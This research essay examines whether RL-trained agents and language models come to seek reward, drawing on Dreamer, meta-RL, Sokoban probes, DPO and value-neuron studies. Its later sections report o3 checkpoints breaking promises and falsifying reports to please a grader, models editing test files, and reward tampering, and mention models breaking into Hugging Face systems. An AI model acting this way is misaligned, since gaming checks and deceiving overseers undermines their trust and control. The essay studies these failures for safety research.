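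But if the robot has never pressed the button, imagination helps it discover tampering only if the world model predicts a high reward for an imagined press. If the model predicts the usual −1 for an ordinary step, the 100 imagined presses will mostly teach the actor that pressing wastes time. The robot then becomes less likely to press the button, and so to find out that the prediction was wrong, than if it had learned only from real experience.

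The reward predictor could learn to predict a high reward for pressing the button from recordings of people pressing it. In Turner's example, a person presses the button each time the trash goes in. If the robot's camera records this, every reward in its data follows both a can in the bin and a hand on the button. If the reward predictor learned to detect the hand rather than the can, it could predict +10 when the robot imagines pressing the button itself. The actor would then learn to press the button, and the first real press would confirm the prediction.

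With continuous actions, the actor may not need to imagine a press. Suppose the robot chooses how far to extend its arm, with an average of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm, and the button is 29 cm away. The arm reaches the button about once in a million attempts. Suppose the predicted return also rises by 0.02 for each extra centimetre, because the networks have learned that a hand close to the button usually comes before reward. In the versions of Dreamer that send gradients through the world model, the gradient at 10 cm is 0.02, so the update makes the arm reach further. If each update adds 0.1 cm, the average reaches the button after 190 updates, even though the early rollouts contained no presses.

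This works only if the predicted return slopes upward along the way. If it is flat up to 29 cm and then jumps, the gradient at 10 cm is zero and the arm stays where it is. DreamerV3 can also follow a slope by comparing sampled reaches of, say, 6 and 14 cm, but the signal is noisier. For a PPO robot that learns from real rewards, the rewards themselves have no such slope because a near miss gets no reward, though errors in the robot's critic could create one.

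An agent with task goals might try to protect them by avoiding the button. The same actor chooses real and imagined actions, so a robot that avoids the button in reality will generally avoid it in imagination too. If avoidance lowers the probability of a press to one in a trillion per decision, 100 million imagined decisions contain an expected 0.0001 presses. But a gradient through the action doesn't depend on presses, so it can keep moving the arm towards the button even if the robot almost never presses it.

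Even a robot that learned to press the button in this way might press it only out of habit and keep pressing it after engineers disconnected the wire.

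## Reward information and planning inside the policy itself

Deleting PPO's critic removes one network that predicts reward, but the policy may still make its own predictions. It could learn from rewards it observes while running, or plan several moves ahead inside its layers. Its action probabilities may also contain information about the rewards used to train it. Researchers have looked for all three in trained networks, and each has different implications for whether a policy seeks reward.

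### A slot machine with swapped arms

Branwen argues that AlphaZero optimises reward, and thinks a policy-gradient method can also produce a policy that does so, even though the method itself does no planning. The argument uses a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms. One network receives no input and learns to pull the left arm, which pays 1 while the right arm pays 0. Engineers then freeze the weights and swap the payoffs. The network keeps pulling left indefinitely because it receives no information about the swap.

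A second network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next, and its input includes the rewards it has received. It trains on two-armed slot machines whose arms sometimes swap rewards. Even with its weights frozen after training, it switches to the other arm after a swap, once a few pulls of the old arm have given no reward.

Probability theory gives a rough idea of when it should change. Suppose the better arm pays out 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and there is a 2% chance that a swap has just happened. A failure on the old arm has a probability of 0.7 after a swap and 0.3 otherwise, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. The odds start at 2 to 98:

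- After four failures: (2 / 98) × 2.33⁴ ≈ 0.6
- After five failures: (2 / 98) × 2.33⁵ ≈ 1.4

After the fifth failure, a swap is more likely than not, so the other arm is the better choice. A network that changes arms at this point behaves as if it had calculated this. But Branwen points out that one line of code could replace the network, by keeping the current arm while the sum of recent rewards is high enough and switching otherwise. So we can't tell from the switch alone what the network computes.

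### Learning from reward with frozen weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) built networks of this kind and called the approach deep meta-reinforcement learning. They used an actor-critic algorithm to train a recurrent network with 48 units. At each step, the network received its last action, its last reward and the current step number as input. In each episode, it made 100 pulls on a new machine with randomly chosen payoff probabilities.

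After 20,000 training episodes, the network was tested with frozen weights on 300 new machines. It lost less reward to bad choices than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms for the problem, but more than the optimal method. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance.

Another of their experiments resembles Branwen's example more closely. The payoff probabilities changed during each episode, quickly in some and slowly in others, and the network had to infer which kind of episode it was in. The network again did better than the standard algorithms and gave recent rewards more weight when the payoffs changed quickly.

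The network could also give up reward now to get more later. In a version with eleven arms and five pulls, nine arms paid 1 and one paid 5. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that paid 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm paid 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others paid 1.4 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Choosing one of the other arms at random and staying with it would have earned 7 on average.

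In another task, the first of two actions led to room A 75% of the time and to room B 25% of the time, and the second action had the opposite odds. One room usually gave a reward and the other usually didn't. If the first action happened to lead to room B and the agent got a reward there, an agent acting on simple habit would repeat the first action, while one that took the odds into account would switch to the second, which leads to room B more often. The network's choices fit the second pattern, which neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning with a model, though Wang and colleagues caution that it has other possible explanations.

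The blog post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* summarises an interview with Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist and co-author of this work. It gives three conditions for such learning to emerge: the system has a memory, its weights are trained by reinforcement learning, and it trains on a series of similar tasks. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the result extremely basic theory. When a policy can't observe everything that matters, its best action depends on what it has seen, which in a bandit problem includes the payoffs.

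Another commenter added that the policy receives reward as just another part of its input. This complicates the claim that the network pursues reward. If the same network were trained without the reward input but with a lamp that lights up whenever an arm gives reward, it could learn to switch arms in the same way. If engineers then froze the network and connected the lamp to the arm that doesn't give reward, the network would follow the lamp, just as the original network would follow false numbers in its reward input. Both networks learn from a signal that accompanied reward in training, and a bandit has no separate task that the network could sacrifice for a higher score.

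The experiments show that a deployed policy can adapt to reward without a critic. To do so, it must receive the reward as an input or be able to infer it from what it observes. Like Branwen's first network, a chatbot that never sees a score or any other sign of how well it did can't learn from its own rewards during deployment.

PPO can also train policies that can infer reward. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used it to train recurrent policies to survive in a simulated landscape with food, water and predators. The reward was 0.5 per step when health, food, drink and energy were all above half, and 0.2 lower for each one below half. The agent observed all four levels, so it had the information needed to work out the reward.

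With their weights frozen, the agents explored new landscapes in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the agents' behaviour planning-like, but it doesn't show whether an agent tracked its reward or only its hunger and thirst. If the researchers had started to reward thirst without changing what the agent observed, a frozen policy could not have responded to the change.

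Language models can learn from rewards in their prompt even without reinforcement learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three simple tasks that required this. Its internal activity contained signals that closely matched temporal-difference errors, which PPO computes with its critic. Altering these signals affected the model's internal estimates of how good each action was. The model had only learned to predict the next token, so a network can compute such errors without a critic or a reward signal in training.

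### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A policy may also predict the consequences of its actions without receiving any reward as input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for such predictions in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no world model and ran no search. Its three-layer recurrent network ran three times before each move.

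By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They tested for each part separately.

To find plans, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square. They did far better than probes given the same square of the raw board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

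The decoded plans usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the agent first planned a short route blocked by a wall, then replaced it with a longer one. These cases suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are selected examples. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plans became more accurate during the wait.

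A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the plans directly. They built puzzles with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
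|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among random probes, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The plans therefore help determine what the agent does. They also developed during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time to think.

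Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban's grid suits a network that stores a set of numbers for every square, but a language model has no such map of its task.

### What the plans leave out

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, investigated what a plan is for in another Sokoban agent with the same architecture. They found that 59 of the network's channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, represent moves in a particular direction. A high number on a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. Clearing the stored contents of these "path channels" lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and clearing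 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The network's weights extend a path one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase it, so that another route can take its place. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. The activations work somewhat like Q-values, since they determine which move the agent prefers.

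But the path channels don't match the reward. In training, the agent received 10 for solving a puzzle, 1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box removed from one and −0.1 for every step. A route with four extra steps therefore earns 0.4 less, but the path channels don't represent this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route because a short path connects a box to its target sooner, and the agent tends to follow the first complete path. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

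They call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence for the search is strong. The goal they found is getting boxes onto targets, and nothing in the search corresponds to the step penalty. Pursuing this goal has almost the same effect as maximising reward in ordinary puzzles, so one could not tell the two apart from scores alone.

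The agent had a value head attached to the same network as its policy. Taufeeque and colleagues think the head estimates the return by roughly counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the value head derives its estimate from the plan instead of guiding the plan. After training, the agent cannot detect a change in what the training process rewards, so it would keep pushing boxes to targets.

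### Reward differences in the policy's probabilities

Information about reward can also remain in a policy that doesn't plan. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the policy for departing from a reference model. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a certain prompt, and π_ref(y) the reference model's probability. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

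The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the policy can make one answer more probable only by making others less so. At the maximum, no such exchange can improve the total. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) must then be the same constant c for every answer:

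r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, the first earns 1 more reward than the second, and β is 0.5. The trained model's odds of writing the first rather than the second are then exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4 to 1. Someone who has both models but has never seen the reward can recover the difference in reward, since 0.5 × log 7.4 is about 1.

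Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used this relationship in 2023 to develop Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in a paper whose subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". DPO takes the loss normally used to train a reward model and replaces the reward with β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The policy then learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model or a critic.

However, this result describes what someone can calculate from the policy and the reference model together. The policy's probabilities alone don't reveal how much of a preference came from reward. A policy that favours an answer by 7.4 to 1 could have learned those odds from a reward difference of 1, or inherited them from the reference model with no reward difference. The formula also applies to a simple table of probabilities, which has no beliefs or goals.

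It also describes only the ideal end point of training. With InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02, a reward difference of 0.1 would multiply the odds by exp(5), or about 148. Real training may stop long before reaching such odds, and a network can't adjust each answer independently of the others.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) tested these ratios in practice. Three language models solved maths problems one paragraph at a time, writing four candidates for each paragraph. Choosing the candidate whose probability had risen most relative to the base model solved 63.5% of the problems on average, while choosing at random solved 66.1%. This shows that recovering a useful reward estimate from a real policy can be difficult. It doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the ratio for a single paragraph only approximates its reward.

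### Neurons that predict success

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a small probe to predict, from one layer's activity, whether a model would answer a problem correctly. They then removed most of the probe's inputs and found that it kept its accuracy with less than 1% of the layer's neurons. They call these neurons "value neurons".

Before the model has written anything, the predictions are only moderately good. Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it won't, the probe assigns the first a higher value about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking the problems by question length is right 62% of the time, and for one model it does better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. By the end of an answer, the probe's figure is mostly above 80%.

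To find out whether a model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues switched off 1% of the neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had trained to solve maths problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%:

| Layer | Value neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Switching off the value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on the model's recall of facts. The model may use an estimate of its chances of success to guide its reasoning, or these neurons may carry other important information. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have unusually large activity, and that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. In layer 3, switching off neurons chosen by a general measure of importance also reduced accuracy, to 48.2%.

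They found a second group of neurons whose activity follows changes in the model's chances of solving the problem. They measured these changes as temporal-difference errors, by sampling several endings before and after each paragraph. They named the neurons "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. When they used a probe of these neurons to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, the models solved 72.3% of the problems on average, about six percentage points more than with random choices.

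An engineer could therefore discard a model's critic and train a separate one on the policy's own activity. The new critic's success would show that the policy contains information about which steps help, but not that the policy was already using it to compare its options.

The information probably doesn't come from PPO's critic either. A PPO-trained model and a second model that started from the same base shared more value neurons than expected by chance. Value neurons also appeared in Llama and Phi models trained to follow instructions. Pretraining may have produced much of what the probes detect, because predicting how a solution will continue often requires judging whether it is going well.

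The reward in these experiments was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so even a perfect probe could not show whether the neurons estimate the chance of being rewarded or the chance of being correct. A person can make the second kind of estimate about a crossword answer even when no prize is offered.

### Encoding reward, computing it and acting for its sake

A network encodes reward if someone can decode reward from the network's activity or weights. It computes reward if it estimates reward from the situation and uses that estimate in further calculations. A network that acts for the sake of reward is a reward-seeker.

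In a DreamerV3 agent, the actor can get worse at a task while the reward predictor stays accurate. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained such agents on four simple grid tasks in turn and kept all earlier experience to train the world model. By the end, the actors' average scores on the second task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. Yet the reward predictor distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had when the task was new, and the critic's estimates remained high.

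The actor received its input from the same world model that supported these predictions. If it had chosen actions by working out which ones led to reward, we might expect it to have kept its skill. But the world model's representations of old tasks also shifted, which could have caused the loss instead.

Nijjer then froze the world model and trained the actor to imitate the best quarter of its imagined rollouts, as ranked by the reward predictor and critic. The skill returned in all three runs without any new experience. The stored reward estimates were accurate enough to retrain the actor, but they had not prevented its earlier failure. The experiments used small agents and only three runs, so they don't rule out that a larger actor could use reward information.

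*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) found subnetworks that preserved the agent's full performance on memory tasks with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time. The study was about memory, but similar methods might reveal whether an actor computes expected reward.

An agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin in the video game CoinRun is an older example of a policy that is good at earning reward without acting for its sake. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it using PPO, with the coin at the end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

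The agent's route doesn't show what its critic had learned. The critic could have assigned a high value to the coin, to the end of the level, or only to the two together, and any of these would have fit the training levels. Even a critic that valued only the coin would not have changed the deployed policy's route.

Researchers could separate the three in a language model by using a question for which the grader would mark the correct answer wrong. For example, they could ask a model for 7 × 9 and mention that the automatic grader's answer key mistakenly lists 54. They would then compare the activity of its value neurons when it considers 63 and when it considers 54. Higher activity for 63 would suggest that the neurons track correctness, and higher activity for 54 would suggest the expected score.

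The model's answer is separate evidence, because the model might work out that 54 will score higher and still write 63, since the user asked for the right answer and 63 is right. If it writes 54, the researchers could suppress the neurons that track the score and see whether the model goes back to 63. They would also need to tell the model that the key has been corrected, since a model that merely copies any number in its prompt would still write 54.

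## Tests of reward-seeking in language models trained with reinforcement learning

A model that reads in its prompt that an answer key is wrong may suspect a test. It might then give the correct answer because it thinks testers approve of honesty, regardless of what it would do in training to get a higher score. Højmark and colleagues saw models react this way when they stated preferences in prompts. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another decided that the mention of a grader was a trap. To avoid this, the researchers changed what models believed before the test began.

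### Why good scores don't reveal the motive

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model on a programming task that could hardcode the expected test outputs but doesn't, because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. Another model solves the task properly without thinking about grading. Both write working code and get full marks. If the two motives make good code equally likely, seeing more good code doesn't change the odds of one motive over the other.

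Training can't weaken a reward-seeking strategy that scores as well as the alternatives. When a reward-seeker does misbehave and developers train against it, the model may only learn more about what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues worry that its behaviour would then improve only where it expects to be graded.

A model's written reasoning reveals some of its reward-seeking, but not all of it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies of the weights saved during training) wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, while their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model targeted the grader without writing about it. OpenAI also found some of the reasoning from the end of the training run so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in an alignment test.

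Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity, and Højmark and colleagues cite two such findings by Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering the activity away from the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second finding is stronger evidence, because steering would not have had these effects if the policy ignored the representation.

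### Invented documents and known loyalties

To measure the contrastive gap defined earlier, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on invented blog posts, company memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences.

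About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, cover each preference, so each copy trains on about 20 million tokens. The documents describe what people or graders want but never show an AI adopting a style, because the model could simply imitate that. The researchers also matched the two sides' documents in number, length and tone.

They tested three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control, because a model has little reason to think about it while programming.

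To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For example, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

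The version trained to please users did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader over users on the other three sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and training instilled the preference for users less firmly than the others. This version had still moved towards users compared with the original, so the method seems more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for determining whom it favours overall.

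### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They ran the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour over these tasks grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between those three parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to anyone they had read about, those gaps should have grown too. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. They concluded that neither possibility could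 adequately explain the trend.

The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on a standard set of multi-step programming exercises and on tasks that combined code with a moral dilemma, where some of the grader's gaps shrank slightly. The researchers don't know why. These tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often while doing them.

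Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model can finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped the two. Each rate below comes from about 300 attempts:

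| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The results don't fit a late checkpoint that cared only about finishing tasks, which would have broken its promise in both conditions. They also don't fit one that followed the leadership, which would have broken its promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty, because the leadership then wanted the task finished. The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, perhaps because the checkpoint already assumed it.

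Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. This is a reason to trust the gap between the two rates more than either rate alone. In a second task, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, promised not to use the tool and used it anyway. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

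### Models that learned to cheat

If the measurement works, it should also pick out models that cheat for reward. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one made from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Both had learned in training to pass programming tasks by editing the test files.

On short Python tasks that could be written with comprehensions or loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't explain why these models also changed their coding style to suit the grader.

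Kimi's results were also weaker on the task with the promise, where its gaps were small or negative. These estimates were very uncertain, mainly because the model almost never used one of the two ways of handling errors. The documents were also about OpenAI, and references to its leadership may have little effect on a model from another company.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on two cheating models trained from the same two original models. The one based on gpt-oss usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating, while the one based on Kimi didn't. Both also cheated in a chess test unlike their training, but sometimes passed up shortcuts that looked obvious to the researchers. Training on loopholes thus seems to make models cheat in ways beyond the specific tricks they learned, but not to make them always seek the highest score.

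### A failed replication and other limits

vigji's failed attempt to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3 was a course project that used published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have made it seek reward, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous in just this way, since they had to revise their own documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably.

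The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The method compares only the parties the researchers chose, so some other influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could affect the model's behavior more than the grader does. Fine-tuning could change more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't compare the models before and after on a broad set of unrelated prompts. More capable models might also detect that a belief had been implanted and hide its effect on their behavior.

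None of these problems easily explains why the same documents affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one. The trend within o3 is therefore better supported than any claim about how strongly o3, or language models in general, seek reward.

### Why varied training might spread reward-seeking

One explanation for the trend is selection. *Physics of RL*, the toy model described earlier, compares attempts in which a model reasons about reward with attempts that rely on task-specific skills. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the number of training environments could matter.

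Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 starts with reasoning about reward, and those attempts always score 1. Ordinary attempts score 0.6 at first, and each update removes 1% of their remaining shortfall. Each update also raises the log-odds of reasoning about reward by 0.05 times the shortfall. The shortfalls over the whole of training add up to

0.4 + 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.99² + … = 0.4 / 0.01 = 40

so the log-odds rise by 0.05 × 40 = 2. This multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and the share of attempts that reason about reward grows from 0.1% to 0.7%. Then it stops growing, because ordinary attempts score just as well.

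Suppose a model trains in ten such environments at once, and an update in one affects the habit of reasoning about reward in each of the others 30% as much, while ordinary skills don't carry over. Each round of training then has 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times the effect on the log-odds, which rise by 7.4 in total. The odds grow about 1,640-fold, from 1:999 to about 1.6:1, so reasoning about reward becomes the majority habit, at 62%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because ordinary skills get less practice as the habit becomes more common.

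If the ordinary skills carried over equally well, the shortfall would disappear 3.7 times as fast and the total rise would return to 2. In the earlier simulations, where reasoning about reward also improves with practice, it only has to carry over at least as well as ordinary skills. *Physics of RL* proposes testing its model by fine-tuning small language models to reason about reward more often at the start, then training them on one environment or several.

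Selection can also act on features inside a network. Soubki and colleagues trained a model on school maths problems with GRPO and tracked three features of its internal activity for 20 updates. To isolate selection, they held each answer's feature scores fixed, so the average scores could change only because some answers became more probable. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but not the size. GRPO has no learned critic, so this kind of selection doesn't require one.

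Researchers at Apollo Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several training pipelines. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with testable quantities.

The o3 experiment doesn't test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because it compares earlier and later points in one run rather than narrower and broader sets of tasks.

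### Reward tampering and Turner's criteria

The older experiments on reward tampering test whether a model will interfere with its own scoring. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code for its own reward function. Although Claude had practised only milder forms of cheating, it rewrote the function in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. Much more capable models have since replaced that version of Claude, so its low rate is weak evidence about current ones.

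*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) rewards tampering directly. In one of its four games, the score is stored in a field that the model can edit, and in another the model gets a higher reward by overstating its confidence that an answer is correct. Exploiting these flaws sometimes left a model's ordinary task scores unchanged or even improved them. The exploits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. Other models could also learn the exploits by training on an exploiting model's answers, but in several cases the exploits were harder to remove when they had been learned through reinforcement learning. The games show that training can teach tampering by rewarding it, while Denison's experiment comes closer to testing whether a model will tamper without having been taught to.

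Turner's standard for a reward optimiser, described earlier, is stricter than that of either experiment. The model must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time and try to influence the reward signal, and it must have acquired this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.

The late o3 checkpoint's 87% isn't the rate that Turner asks about, because the model sacrificed honesty to finish the task when it broke its promise. Code with single quotation marks works as well as code with double ones, so using them doesn't sacrifice the task either. In tests built to bring out reward-seeking, some o3 checkpoints searched for and read their grading scripts in up to a third of samples, but reading a script doesn't change the score.

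Redwood Research's cheating models come closer, because they edited the tests that determined their reward. But training had rewarded them for doing this, and similar models still did not take some obvious shortcuts. To apply Turner's criteria, researchers could give a model many tasks in which it can either repair a program and receive no score, or leave the program broken and write a perfect score into the record.

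Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, now thinks models seek reward fairly consistently, and cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI platform. Training had presumably never rewarded a break-in, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high reward. If the aim was to change a score, the break-in would resemble the interference Turner describes. But one incident isn't enough to tell how often a model would prefer reward to the task. Meinke sometimes prefers the term "score-seeking", because a model may be trying to please any overseer it imagines, without thinking about training rewards in particular.

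These experiments are therefore consistent with Turner's prediction about tampering. They count against a broader claim, which Turner no longer makes, that language models are unlikely to choose actions because they expect a grader to reward them.

### An experiment that would vary the critic

The experiments above vary the length of training, the training tasks or the model's beliefs, but not the critic, so they cannot separate the effect of a critic from that of the rewards. In the toy model, the pressure towards reward-seeking comes entirely from differences in score, not from a critic.

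The comparison of GRPO, PPO with a separate critic and PPO with a shared critic, suggested earlier, would change two things at once. A shared critic supplies advantages, and it also trains the policy's own layers to predict return. Adding a fourth design separates these effects:

| | Policy's layers not trained to predict return | Policy's layers trained to predict return |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages from the group's average | GRPO | GRPO with an added value head that supplies no advantages |
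| Advantages from a critic | PPO with a separate critic | PPO with a shared critic |

If the gaps in the grader's favour were 20 and 35 points in the top row and 21 and 36 in the bottom row, learning to predict return would have added 15 points and the critic's advantages only 1. If both gaps in the bottom row were clearly larger than those above them, the critic's way of assigning credit would be the likelier cause. Four similar gaps would suggest that rewards produce reward-seeking with or without a critic. A further control could give GRPO an extra head that predicts something unrelated to reward, such as the day of the week mentioned in the prompt, to test whether any additional training of the shared layers has the same effect.

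All runs should start from the same weights and use the same prompts, rewards and amount of varied training. The researchers should compare runs at equal scores, since one method may learn faster. They would also need tasks with loopholes, because if rewards matched the task perfectly, none of the designs might produce a reward-seeker, and the researchers would learn nothing about the critic.

Chance could also determine the result, because what a model tries early in training can affect what it ultimately learns. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer effect. If repeated runs of one design produced gaps with a standard deviation of 10 points, eight runs per design would give a standard error of 10 × √(2/8) = 5 points for the difference between two designs. A true difference of 15 points would then be three standard errors, which would be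 easy to distinguish from chance.

The measurement would need 12 fine-tuned copies per run, or 384 for all 32 runs, to test three style choices in both directions for two comparisons: the grader against users, and users against the leadership. Højmark and colleagues have released their documents, so other researchers could reuse them. Those researchers should include a model already known to seek reward, to check that the documents work before treating a small gap as evidence that a model does not seek reward.

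### A comparable test for Dreamer

Documents can't change what a Dreamer robot expects, but recordings can. Suppose researchers train a robot to put cans in the bin and then freeze its actor. They make two copies of its world model and continue training both on the same recordings of cans landing in the bin and in the laundry basket. The images and actions are identical, but in one set the bin earns +10, and in the other the basket does. The measure is

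gap = share of cans put in the basket when the basket pays − share when the bin pays

If the researchers retrain only the reward predictor's own layer, the expected gap must be zero, because the actor never receives that layer's output. New reward information can reach the frozen actor only through the encoder and sequence model, so the test must retrain those parts on the new rewards too. This could also corrupt the actor's input, and the robot might then miss both containers. Several runs, with the roles of bin and basket swapped in some, would help distinguish a real response to the new rewards from such damage.

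A planner that searches with the same two world models provides a check. It should take the can to whichever container its model predicts will yield reward. If the planner switches containers but the actor keeps going to the bin, the world model contains the new reward information and the actor isn't using it.
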